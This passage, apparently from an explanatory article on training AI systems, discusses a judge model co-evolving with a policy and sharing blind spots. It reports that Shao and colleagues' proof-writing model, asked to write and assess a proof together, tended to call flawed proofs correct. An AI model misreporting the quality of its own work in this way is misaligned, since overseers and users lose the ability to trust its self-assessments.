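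That arrangement lets the judge improve along with the policy, but the two may also share blind spots. Shao and colleagues saw a related problem before they trained their proof writer to assess itself. When asked to write and evaluate a proof in the same response, it tended to label the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws.
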